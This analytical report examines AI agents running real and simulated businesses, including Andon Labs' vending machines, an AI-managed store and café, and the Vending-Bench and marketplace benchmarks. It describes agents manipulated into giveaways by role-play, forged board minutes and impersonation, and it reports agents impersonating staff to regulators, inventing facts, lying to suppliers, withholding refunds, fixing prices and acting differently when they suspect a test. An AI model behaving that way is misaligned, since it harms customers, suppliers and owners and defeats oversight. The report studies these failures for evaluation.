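Andon Labs attributes the episode partly to a lack of general reasoning, on the grounds that no human would sell a Cybertruck for $1. The agent's bookkeeping was poor. Its urgent message listed Ben's $1,000 as a "major cash injection", even though it had let him pay with credit. But it multiplied correctly when Ben asked it to, and it added up the costs as soon as someone raised the subject. It could therefore work out that the scheme was ruinous, but did so only when prompted.

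The agent may have been working toward a goal other than profit. A customer had asked it to begin every message with scores out of ten for trust and business, and Andon thinks it cared far more about those scores than about profit. Ben got ten out of ten for both while he was emptying the shop. Because the scores appeared in every message, the latest text in the agent's context window was always about how well it was getting on with its customers, while the instruction to make a profit was further back.

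Andon found that it could correct its agents' behavior by reminding them of the profit goal and asking them to consider whether a plan was feasible. Well-meaning customers could do this too. Andon gives no figures, so we don't know how often reminders worked or how long the effect lasted. If they worked as described, the agents were able to behave more sensibly and had been neglecting the goal. Another possible explanation is that the agents tended to agree with anyone who messaged them, including a person telling them to be careful.

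At least one absurd price resulted from impersonation rather than a concession. Andon's software once showed agents only the names of Slack users, so people copied an Andon employee's profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent treated them as its operator because it had no way to tell the difference. No order went through, because a person still had to approve purchases.

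### Growth without a grab for power

The same machines provide a small test of the idea that agents with a goal will seek power. Andon watched for this by having other AI models check the agents' messages and by analyzing longer records afterward. It also gave the agents a place to write private notes, told them nobody else could read the notes, and then read them. The agents tried to enter new markets and find more customers, as a growing business would. Andon saw none of them collect sensitive information about customers, resist maintenance or refuse to be shut down. In one office, two agents worked under an AI chief executive for months without trying to overrule or get around it.

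The agents' language was much more alarming than their actions. When customers wanted refunds and Andon's staff didn't respond for about half an hour, the AI chief executive wrote pages in capital letters about a "nuclear" payment crisis and the end of its "empire". It also created many useless notes and tasks. Andon never saw an agent do anything as extreme as this language, but warns that such escalation could be dangerous in other settings.

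The agents sought resources when the business needed them, but Andon didn't see them try to gain more than that or secure their own survival. This is weak evidence against instrumental convergence, because a vending machine agent whose purchases need human approval has few easy ways to acquire resources.

### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic and Andon installed a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for about three weeks. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, Claudius started with $1,000 and could make purchases of up to $80 on its own. The journalist Joanna Stern stocked the machine and described what happened in an article that To Vima republished.

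The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model from Anthropic's own first phase. It kept to the rules while only a handful of people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, persuaded Claudius over more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in a Moscow basement. It finally announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All" and made everything free. This was supposed to last a day, but another journalist, Rob Barry, told Claudius that it was breaking a Journal rule about disclosing someone's identity and had to stop charging. The rule did not exist, but Claudius set every price to zero.

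Around the same time, Claudius approved a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, although the Journal returned the PlayStation. The PlayStation cost several times Claudius's spending limit, so a person presumably approved that purchase too.

After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and brought in Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive from its own shop. Cash ended the free offer, and for a while Claudius rejected requests for lower prices and special orders. Long then returned with a forged document stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the Journal's staff. She also had minutes of an invented board meeting, at which the board had suspended all for-profit sales and Cash's authority to approve things. Claudius told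 Cash. After some agitated discussion between the two, Cash accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

The three giveaways are different kinds of failure. Long's first one depended on hours of role-play. Even if Claudius sincerely believed it was a Soviet machine, that belief gave it no reason to drop the goal in its instructions, so this looks like accommodation. Barry lied about a rule on disclosing identities, but such a rule has no obvious bearing on the price of chips, so Claudius gave up more than the lie required. With the forged minutes, the agents may have thought they were obeying their owners. If so, they were credulous, and they were careless not to ask Andon, which would have taken one message.

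Claudius and Cash accepted a new purpose because of a PDF, whereas Omohundro's chess robot would have resisted any such change to its goal. The two agents acted as if whoever was in charge could set their goal, and they were easily misled about who was in charge.

Anthropic and Andon suggested that Claudius may have broken down because its context window filled up with conversations. That is plausible after 140 messages, but it doesn't explain why the agents accepted documents they had only just received. The customers clearly mattered as well. That autumn, Sonnet 4.5 was also running Anthropic's own shop, which was profitable by then. In the newsroom, much the same agent faced dozens of new, adversarial customers and went broke. Logan Graham of Anthropic called the journalists the "most eloquent" testers he had ever seen and said earlier models would have done far worse.

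### Luna's store in San Francisco

Andon Market opened on April 10, 2026, on Union Street in San Francisco. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon signed a three-year lease, gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the name, stock, prices and opening hours. It also hired the staff, whom Andon formally employs. According to Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input.

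KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which Andon's founders thought unlikely. By August the balance had fallen to $61,200, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who visited about a month later, when screens in the store showed roughly $60,000 left and revenue was far below what Andon paid to run the model. The reporter found no other shoppers on a sunny afternoon and described the stock as a hodgepodge of joke gifts.

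Luna's best-known failure was its handling of an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook six days before hiring. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarizing an article in The Decoder, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days meant a formal warning under the handbook, and more could mean dismissal. Luna recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, and for months it went no further than giving warnings and arranging extra training. 凤凰网's *全球首例AI老板炒员工真相* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Luna once told the worker not to worry too much about being late.

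Andon's explanation is that the handbook had disappeared from Luna's memory. When staff told Luna to look up its rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit, it first proposed a written warning. After more prompting, it recommended dismissal, which people at Andon reviewed and carried out.

Forgetting the handbook explains why Luna didn't apply its rule. It explains the reassurance less well, because a manager who wants sales should know without a handbook that customers can't buy anything while the store is locked. Once, when the employee was working alone, the store opened 68 minutes late. Luna was also lenient at first about other conduct. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, describes how Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then changed its mind, but the worker bought the snacks anyway. Later, when the worker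 announced another trip that would leave the store unattended, Luna firmly ordered the worker to stop.

Luna's leniency toward the worker therefore looks like a mixture of poor memory and accommodation. The dismissal is also weak evidence of firmness, since an accommodating agent would go along with a manager who keeps asking whether an employee should stay. Barmann similarly writes that the humans seemed to have led Luna to its decision.

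Petersson attributed the store's losses to overly lenient management, according to Ynetnews. Lateness can explain little of them, because even if all 17 late arrivals had kept the store shut for 68 minutes, it would have lost only about 19 hours of trade, and few people were coming in anyway. The choice of stock and the cost of the model are likelier causes. Luna made several poor decisions that no customer had talked it into. Early on, it ordered far too many candles, as Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) relates, and too many toilet seat covers. Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* also mentions that Luna set up no window displays.

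Some of Luna's errors came from limited perception. It repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk, Felix Carson, to pick it up. In an IEEE Spectrum interview quoted by Slashdot, Carson said it was almost as if he ran the store alongside "an AI that has a checklist". He still called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility when employees needed time off.

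Like the agents of 2025, Luna made things up in conversation. Moneywise reports that Luna told an NBC reporter why it stocked a particular brand of tea, then emailed within minutes to admit that the store sold no tea. It blamed a tendency to make up plausible details "under conversational pressure". In an interview with Sherwood News, it had listed tea first among its products.

### Mona's café in Stockholm

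The café opened in mid-April 2026 under Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona had a budget of about $21,000 and instructions to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself. Because Andon asked for an easygoing manager, some leniency toward staff and customers would count as following its instructions.

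Mona set up electricity and internet, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. The café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. By mid-May, however, Mona had spent more than $16,000 of the budget, some of it on one-time setup costs. Six months later the café was still not profitable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that running the model often costs at least as much as the day's revenue.

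Mona's worst orders had little to do with pleasing anyone. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post in which Andon says Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

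Hanna Petersson of Andon told the Associated Press that Mona forgets past orders once they drop out of its context window. This could explain repeated orders, such as too much bread one day and none the next, but not the eggs or the canned tomatoes, which were bad ideas the first time. Those were failures of judgment by an agent that was trying to keep a kitchen supplied but didn't understand the kitchen. Nobody asked Mona for eggs, so these failures differ from selling credit at two cents on the dollar because a customer asked.

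In other episodes, Mona pushed too hard. PYMNTS reports that it impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. It sent suppliers several messages headed "EMERGENCY" when it needed to correct an order, and applied to the police for outdoor seating with a sketch of a street it had never seen. Willison objects that such experiments waste the time of people who never agreed to take part. An agent that was merely agreeable, or did as little as possible, would be unlikely to cause these problems.

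Mona accepted promotional offers and lost money on an event for the sake of "strategic exposure", according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates*. This decision is harder to classify, because new cafés do spend money to become known, but Claudius gave the same kind of reason for buying a PlayStation.

### Newer models, and a company with something to sell

Newer models seem somewhat less accommodating. Accounts of the store and the café contain nothing like the free cubes of 2025 or the Happy Hour credit, and Andon's founders say that Claudius now holds its prices better. But the new businesses also give customers less opportunity to bargain. A visitor to Andon Market picks up a telephone, names a product and taps a card, whereas customers of the office machines can argue with the agent on Slack for days. Luna's long conversations are with its employees and the press,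 and it remained too obliging with them.

It's also unclear how much of any change is due to the models. Stan names Luna's model as Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TechFeed gives Claude Opus 4.8, so Andon may have switched models partway through. Mona runs on a different company's model, works in a different trade, and has an instruction to be easygoing.

Much of the evidence comes from Andon, which has a commercial interest in it. Its profile at the startup investor Y Combinator describes plans to "launch and scale autonomous organizations". In September 2026 it opened a waiting list for Pion, an agent meant to run any company by itself. Barmann calls Andon Market a store with no clear purpose except to market the startup. Andon benefits both from stories about exploding eggs, which bring publicity, and from stories about improvement, which help to sell Pion. Petersson told Inc. that developers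 are increasingly training models to be "more ruthless and follow goals". He was giving a warning about firing people, but a buyer could hear it as a recommendation. Because of Andon's commercial interest, the accounts by Stern and the SFGate reporter carry more weight, and both describe businesses that were losing money.

A fairer comparison would put a 2026 model in charge of the Journal's machine, with the same reporters and the same forged minutes.

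## Vending-Bench: the same trade in simulation, with orders to maximize

Before Andon Labs put vending machines into offices, its founders built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business used as a standard test for comparing models. Language models play the wholesalers, and a formula determines most of the customers' behavior. In the current version, the agent has orders to do "whatever it takes" to maximize its bank balance, a much stronger instruction than Claudius had in Anthropic's office. If agents are lax only because nobody tells them to push harder, they should not be lax in this test.

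### The first version

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a vending machine with twelve slots, and charged it $2 a day. The agent searched the web for wholesalers and ordered by email. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies using real information about each company, and the goods arrived a few days later. A second agent did the physical jobs, such as filling the machine and collecting the cash. A formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, weather, season and variety of products on offer.

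None of these jobs is hard, and Vending-Bench tested whether a model could keep doing them for months. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's net worth, including unsold stock at its wholesale price.

Each model had five runs, and the results varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, finished with an average of $2,218. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet's worst run made no sales and ended at $476. Only three of its five runs finished above the starting $500, so those three must have averaged about $3,370. OpenAI's o3-mini made money in four of its five runs but averaged only $907. On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended. Sonnet's sales lasted for 82 percent of the simulated days, and those of the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku for 13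 percent.

### Deliveries, fees and the FBI

Most of the collapses began when the agent mistakenly assumed that an order had arrived. After each order, it received an email with an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, it told the second agent to fill the machine, although the goods might come later in the day. The second agent had nothing to load and reported an error. The models often concluded that something had gone badly wrong, whereas a person would have waited for the delivery notice or checked again later.

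Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. It couldn't stock the machine, and it wrongly believed the rules would end the business after ten days without sales. It announced that it was closing down. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it decided this was theft and wrote to the FBI about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". The scaffold sends a standard reminder to carry on whenever an agent fails to use a tool. Sonnet replied, "The business is dead, and this is now solely a law enforcement matter." It did no more business for the rest of the run, which went on for nearly 700 messages, including the reminders.

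Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing the tools it was going to use instead of using them, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a wholesaler of charging it and sending nothing. It wrote to the wholesaler every day and eventually demanded $30,926.50 within one second. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed and begged for something else to do. Hundreds of messages later, it noticed the date on an old delivery email and went on to make some sales.

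Sonnet and o3-mini ran the shop well in other runs, so they were capable of the task. Still, these collapses are hard to describe as weak pursuit of the goal. Haiku was extremely persistent, but it was chasing a refund for goods that had arrived. Sonnet stopped trading because it believed the business no longer existed, so it had no reason to restock. The models went wrong earlier, when they drew a drastic conclusion from one error message. One more tool call to check the inventory would have corrected them.

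Backlund and Petersson doubt that limited memory caused the collapses. They capped the context window at 30,000 tokens, and Sonnet stopped selling, on average, 51 days after the window filled. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, did worse with a longer window than with a shorter one. The growing amount of text was therefore probably not the main problem, but an agent could still have needed a fact on day 100 that had dropped out of the window weeks before.

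The behavior closest to plain laxity appeared when the founders removed the daily fee. A maximizer would sell at least as much without the fee, because each can brings the same profit and the agent has more money for stock. GPT-4o mini sold no more than it had with the fee, and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. It acted as if its aim were to stay solvent, which takes no work without a fee. But the test used one small model with five runs per setting, and its results were erratic in every condition.

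### A simulated year with one score

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version. The agent still starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but it now runs the business for a full simulated year and is scored only on its bank balance at the end. Some wholesalers try to cheat it, and even the honest ones open with high prices and expect to haggle. Deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for taking notes and setting reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The research group Epoch AI, which republishes the results, explains in its own *Vending-Bench 2* that each model's headline score is the average of five runs. Andon has used six for some recent models.

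Andon wanted the agents to know exactly what to optimize for. One sentence of the instructions, about making profits by stocking popular products, is almost the same as the one Claudius had, but the others are much firmer. The agent's "primary goal is to maximize profits and your bank account balance" over the year, and it will be "judged solely" on that balance. It also has orders to do whatever it takes, according to a February 2026 news story on the site of the broadcaster Radio Royal. The instructions don't specify how much profit is enough, so an agent that settles for a modest profit has set that threshold itself.

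### Scores in 2026

Claude Opus 4.6, which Andon tested in February 2026, averaged about $8,018. Opus 5 had set a record of about $11,182 by the beginning of August, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had passed $15,500 by late September. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest average so far, $16,484, according to a November report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The table lists selected single-player results.

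| Model | Average final balance | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | September 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | September 2026 |
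| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | September 2026 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 are only $245 apart, and Andon gives margins of about ±$2,100 and ±$1,200 respectively, so a few more runs could easily reverse their order. Newer models also don't always earn more. Opus 5.5, for example, made almost $2,000 less than Opus 5. But the record has roughly doubled since February, and some model families have improved much faster. Grok 4.3 finished with $35, while Grok 4.7, three versions later in Andon's list, finished with more than $10,000.

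The best models no longer slow down over the year as the models of early 2025 did. Andon Labs reports that the top performers use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by haggling persistently or by finding better suppliers. An agent with its own idea of "enough" would probably ease off after a profitable spring, so the steady rate is evidence against such a limit.

Ability alone could still explain the higher balances. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on a related vending-business benchmark, makes the general point that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. To learn more, one has to examine what the agents wrote and did during their runs.

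Those records show that several of the top scorers cheated. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models lied to suppliers, and that Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels whenever it had competitors. These agents did not pursue profit weakly, so weak goal pursuit is not a fixed trait of language-model agents.

### The Arena is a separate test

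The agent has no competitors in the single-player test, but Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents in charge of machines at the same location, where they can email each other, trade, start price wars or agree on prices. Andon scores each agent separately. In four Arena games against each other, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. Each earned more in the single-player test. An Arena score also depends on the rivals, so it can't be compared directly with a single-player score or with a score from a game between other models.

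Press reports often mix up the two tests. On Andon's leaderboard, $11,182 is Opus 5's single-player average. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents it as the result of a year of "competitive" operation. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) attributes it to a game in which Opus 5 faced GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

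In that game, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. The mistake matters because it could lead readers of the trade press to conclude that Opus 5 owed its record to price fixing, which is impossible in a test without rivals.

### Opus 4.8: better behavior, lower earnings

In May 2026 Andon tested Claude Opus 4.8, whose restraint appears to have reduced its profit. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and another Claude model, Mythos Preview, had all shown deceptive or power-seeking behavior, which included lying about having paid refunds and using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the new model still fixed prices, though less often, but showed none of the other behavior. It also did much worse than the previous Opus and Sonnet models in the single-player test. As of late September, its average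 was not among the ten highest on Andon's leaderboard, where the tenth was $7,343.

An honest agent can earn less because it pays refunds that a less scrupulous one would withhold. Under an order to do whatever it takes, paying them would count as weak pursuit of the goal, though few owners would object. If honesty explained the result, Opus 4.8 would be a good example of an agent that put something else above profit.

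But Andon's account of where the money went suggests ordinary bad management. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". It also often left its machine mostly empty. Scruples would not explain either behavior. It accepted prices roughly twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. It rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run and kept overlapping notes under names such as biz_state and BUSINESS_STATE. In the Arena, where customers nearly always choose the cheapest option, it priced Coke well above its rivals and kept the price up even after sales stopped, reasoning about "premium positioning".

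The sums support this reading. In Radio Royal's story, Opus 4.6 saved hundreds of dollars by avoiding refunds. Opus 4.8 trailed Opus 4.7 by thousands, and one fraudulent membership cost more than many years of refunds would at Opus 4.6's rate. Opus 4.8's reluctance to join cartels may have hurt its results in the Arena, but it cannot have lowered its single-player score.

Bargaining is the one place where honesty may have reduced earnings. Lying about a rival's prices can work. In a later test, Opus 5.5 invented a quote and the new supplier matched it. If Opus 4.7 got some of its low prices this way, honesty explains part of the gap between the two models, though Andon Labs doesn't break the gap down. But a high score doesn't require lying. Andon reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it earned more than GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and every Claude model on the leaderboard.

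The strongest evidence against the restraint explanation is that Opus 4.8 did much better at a lower reasoning setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs had first run it at "Max" reasoning effort, and was surprised enough by the result to repeat the test at "High". At Max, the model had produced about five times as many reasoning tokens, which filled its context window sooner, so the scaffold had to compact its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs therefore suspects that the model did worse at Max because it kept losing its memory of the business.

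Andon didn't test that mechanism separately, for example by giving the model a larger window at Max. But even if the explanation is wrong, the model's score at Max was not the limit of its ability, since it did the same job better in other conditions. Lack of effort was not the problem either, since it did worse when it reasoned more. Moral restraint could explain the improvement only if the model had fewer scruples at the lower setting, which seems unlikely.

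When Opus 4.8 declined unethical deals, it seemed to do so more from fear of the consequences than on principle. In one case it refused a price agreement because colluding was "risky and probably against the rules". Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, explained a similar refusal by saying that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. An agent that stays out of a cartel for fear of a penalty in the simulation could still be protecting its bank balance, as a maximizer with the same fear would.

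Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called Claude Fable 5's conduct a step back toward that of earlier models and described how models rationalize their actions. Opus 5.5 then rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part in it, but it lied to suppliers and refused to pay refunds. Despite this misconduct, it earned less than Opus 5.

### An agent that suspected a test

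Opus 4.8 was often aware that it was in a simulation. This sometimes let it excuse misconduct on the grounds that nobody real would suffer, and sometimes made it more cautious, because it wondered what punishments the designers might have programmed.

Claude Fable 5.2 took its suspicions further in November, and came only twelfth. According to 新智元, citing a post by Andon, the model knew that it was in a test and remembered the paper about it. It recalled that every product had a price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to price), a reference price and a base level of sales, which accurately describes the formula Backlund and Petersson published. It suspected a setup when a supplier went out of business, took customer complaints for test questions, and doubted that the companies it dealt with were genuine.

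Some of this was correct, because Andon builds fraud, bankruptcies and refund demands into the simulation. But the model also became timid. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices. It haggled weakly and paid 40 percent more for the same goods. It also had trouble with its memory, and Andon considers the fear of risk only one cause of the low score.

A maximizer would also place small orders if it thought a supplier was likely to disappear with the money. As an invented example, suppose a can costs $1.40 in small, safe orders and $1 in a large order that may never arrive. If the chance of losing the large order is p, each can that does arrive costs on average

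$1 / (1 − p),

which reaches $1.40 when p is about 29 percent. Below that level of risk, caution is the more expensive choice. An agent can estimate the risk from its own orders over the course of a year, so continued timidity would be a fault even if the first small orders were sensible. Opus 4.8 made the opposite mistake with the same kind of supplier, and trusted people who were robbing it.

### Why the real shops are a poor comparison

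Claudius lost money in an office in 2025, while the models of 2026 make thousands of dollars in simulation under orders to maximize. This comparison doesn't show that the orders made the difference, because the first Claudius ran on a much older model than any in the table above, and newer models have also done better in the real shop. Measuring the effect of the wording would require running the same model in the same simulation under both the office instruction and the stricter one.

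Employees at Anthropic could plead with Claudius for days to get a discount, but most customers in the simulation never write to the agent. If a price is too high, the formula lowers sales. The few customers who do write want refunds. Most of the bargaining is with wholesalers, who want the agent to pay more, so an agent that tends to give way to whoever is writing to it would overpay for stock rather than give products away. The high prices that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.2 accepted could reflect this tendency, but they could equally reflect poor bargaining.

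The stakes also differ, because nobody loses anything when a simulated business fails. An agent that has worked this out may take risks or tell lies that it would avoid in a real shop, or it may be more careful than usual because it thinks someone is grading it. TechRepublic likewise cautions that Opus 5's conduct in the simulation does not prove it would act that way in a live business. The simulated agent also has less support than the office agents had, because it is told to expect no help from the company it works for.

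High scores in simulation have not carried over to every real business. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test, published by Andon in December 2026, in which three current models started 15 small companies with $1,000 each. All 15 lost money in 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales.

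## Agents that bargain and buy for their users

In the shops, the agents were mostly sellers, and their customers gained from every concession. An agent that buys for a user will overpay if it gives way to sellers. Even when no seller pressures it, it can let the user down by accepting an adequate offer instead of looking for a better one.

### A market of restaurants and contractors

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market in which language-model agents represented both customers and businesses. In the larger version, 100 agents bought for customers and 300 sold for businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or home-improvement contractors. A customer might want crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The buying agent searched for businesses, sent them questions, received priced proposals and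 paid for one.

The researchers told each buying agent to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price. They scored each purchase as

utility = V × F − P,

where P is the price, F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and V is what a satisfactory order is worth to the customer. They set V at twice the average price of the items. If an order costs $20 on average, a customer who gets it for $18 gains $22, while one who pays $18 at a restaurant without the live music loses $18. The formula doesn't include time, so waiting for another proposal cost the customer nothing.

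The agents seldom waited for more proposals before buying. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a shorter account of the study on the company's website, reports that GPT-4o bought from the business whose proposal arrived first every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 93.3 percent of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 86.7 percent and gpt-oss-20b in 80 percent. Among the models that bought anything, the lowest rate in either market was 60 percent, for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors. The percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each model made only about 15 purchases per market. Even so, 14 out of 15 is far above the one-third expected from an agent choosing at random among three proposals.

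Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by fake awards, invented reviews and scare stories about competitors, so gullibility doesn't explain its choices. It also showed little preference for businesses at the top of the search results, so its choices depended on which proposal arrived first.

It is harder to say how much favoring the first proposal hurt customers, because Bansal and colleagues give no separate figure for it. They used identical businesses to test the effect of search rankings, but they don't say whether the proposals in the test of arrival order differed. If the proposals were equally good, taking the first one did no harm. In another experiment, the agents received the three best matches without having to search, and GPT-4.1 came very close to the best possible total for its customers. If it favored first proposals there too, the habit can't have hurt customers much when all the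 options were good.

Customers lost much more when the search returned many poor options. Raising the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total utility by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, 44 percent with GPT-5 (on minimal reasoning) and 4.3 percent with GPT-4o. The researchers suspect that agents with more results contact more unsuitable businesses, receive worse early proposals, and accept them. Early acceptance is probably only part of the problem, since Microsoft reports that Sonnet 4 frequently contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred businesses and still did worse than when it had three to consider, so contacting more businesses doesn't help an agent that chooses badly among the replies.

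### Three offers arriving in turn

Bansal and colleagues write that the agents seem to be "satisficing with the first acceptable offer", but a satisficer needs a threshold that some offers would fail. In an invented example, a meal is worth $40 to a customer, and three restaurants that meet every requirement send proposals ten minutes apart, at $22, $19 and $16. The satisficer in the table accepts any price up to $20.

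| Buying agent | Price paid | Customer's gain | Money left unclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first offer | $22 | $18 | $6 |
| Satisficer | $19 | $21 | $3 |
| Waits and compares all three | $16 | $24 | $0 |

With a threshold of $25, the satisficer would also stop at $22, so its purchases would look the same as those of an agent that accepts anything. A bad first offer would distinguish the two. If the first restaurant asked for $30, or offered a $15 meal without the live music, the satisficer would keep waiting and the other agent would pay. Bansal and colleagues report no such test, so their results fit both a satisficer with a low threshold and an agent that never compared offers.

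### Whether the agents compare anything

A later experiment on shopping websites helps distinguish between these explanations. For *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated sites and wrote requests that each had exactly one best product. Each request combined firm requirements, such as a laptop under $1,000, with preferences, such as the lightest one available. Every site had a neutral version and a version that offered the same products at the same prices but used common sales practices, such as sponsored listings and fees that appear late, to promote products other than the best one. Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6 percent of attempts on the neutral versions and 17.3 percent on the versions with these sales practices.

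The hardest tasks had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at high reasoning effort, bought the best product in 90 percent of attempts on the neutral site. On the site that promoted other products, it failed in all 50 attempts. Although the user had asked for the best product, the model satisficed each time, stopping on the first page and buying something that met the requirements but wasn't the best.

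A further test showed that the agent did compare the products it looked at. The researchers stated the same two preferences in different orders. The agent bought the product that was best on the first-stated preference, among those it had inspected, in 45 of 50 purchases with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. It inspected only a handful of products, ignored the remaining pages, and gave the first preference a priority that the user hadn't.

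Some failures came from comparing products incorrectly. Li and colleagues identified 23 cases in which an agent found the best product but rejected it because it misread, forgot or misjudged a fact, most often by confusing the list price with the full price. More persistence would help in these cases only if the agent used it to check its facts.

GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the large site when the researchers gave it a fixed written version of the request and a tool for checking, before it paid, whether it had finished searching and settled the facts. With both, it bought the best product in 80 percent of attempts, after failing every time without them. It succeeded in 66.7 percent of attempts with the checking tool alone, but in only 13.3 percent with a prompt that gave much the same advice. Each figure comes from about 15 attempts, but the differences are large. Similarly, in Anthropic's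 shop, a required price check seemed to work better than a manager who demanded profit.

The early stopping on that site therefore looks like weak pursuit, although further checks do take time. In the researchers' main set of tests, they made a purchase take about 2.6 times as long, which is reasonable when choosing a laptop but perhaps not when choosing a pen.

The restaurant agents may have had a different problem. On a shopping site, all the products are available from the start, but an agent that pays for the first proposal before a second arrives has nothing to compare it with. To compare proposals, it would have had to wait and check its messages again.

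### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them for a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then haggled on Slack without consulting anyone, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Afterward the employees exchanged the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

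In one negotiation, an agent with up to $100 to spend on a bicycle found a broken folding bike for about $75. It pointed out the faults and offered $55, then agreed with the seller's agent on $65, about $10 below the asking price.

The company ran three other versions of the market, in which the deals were simulated. In the real market and one of these, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial because the median price was $12. Participants also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them.

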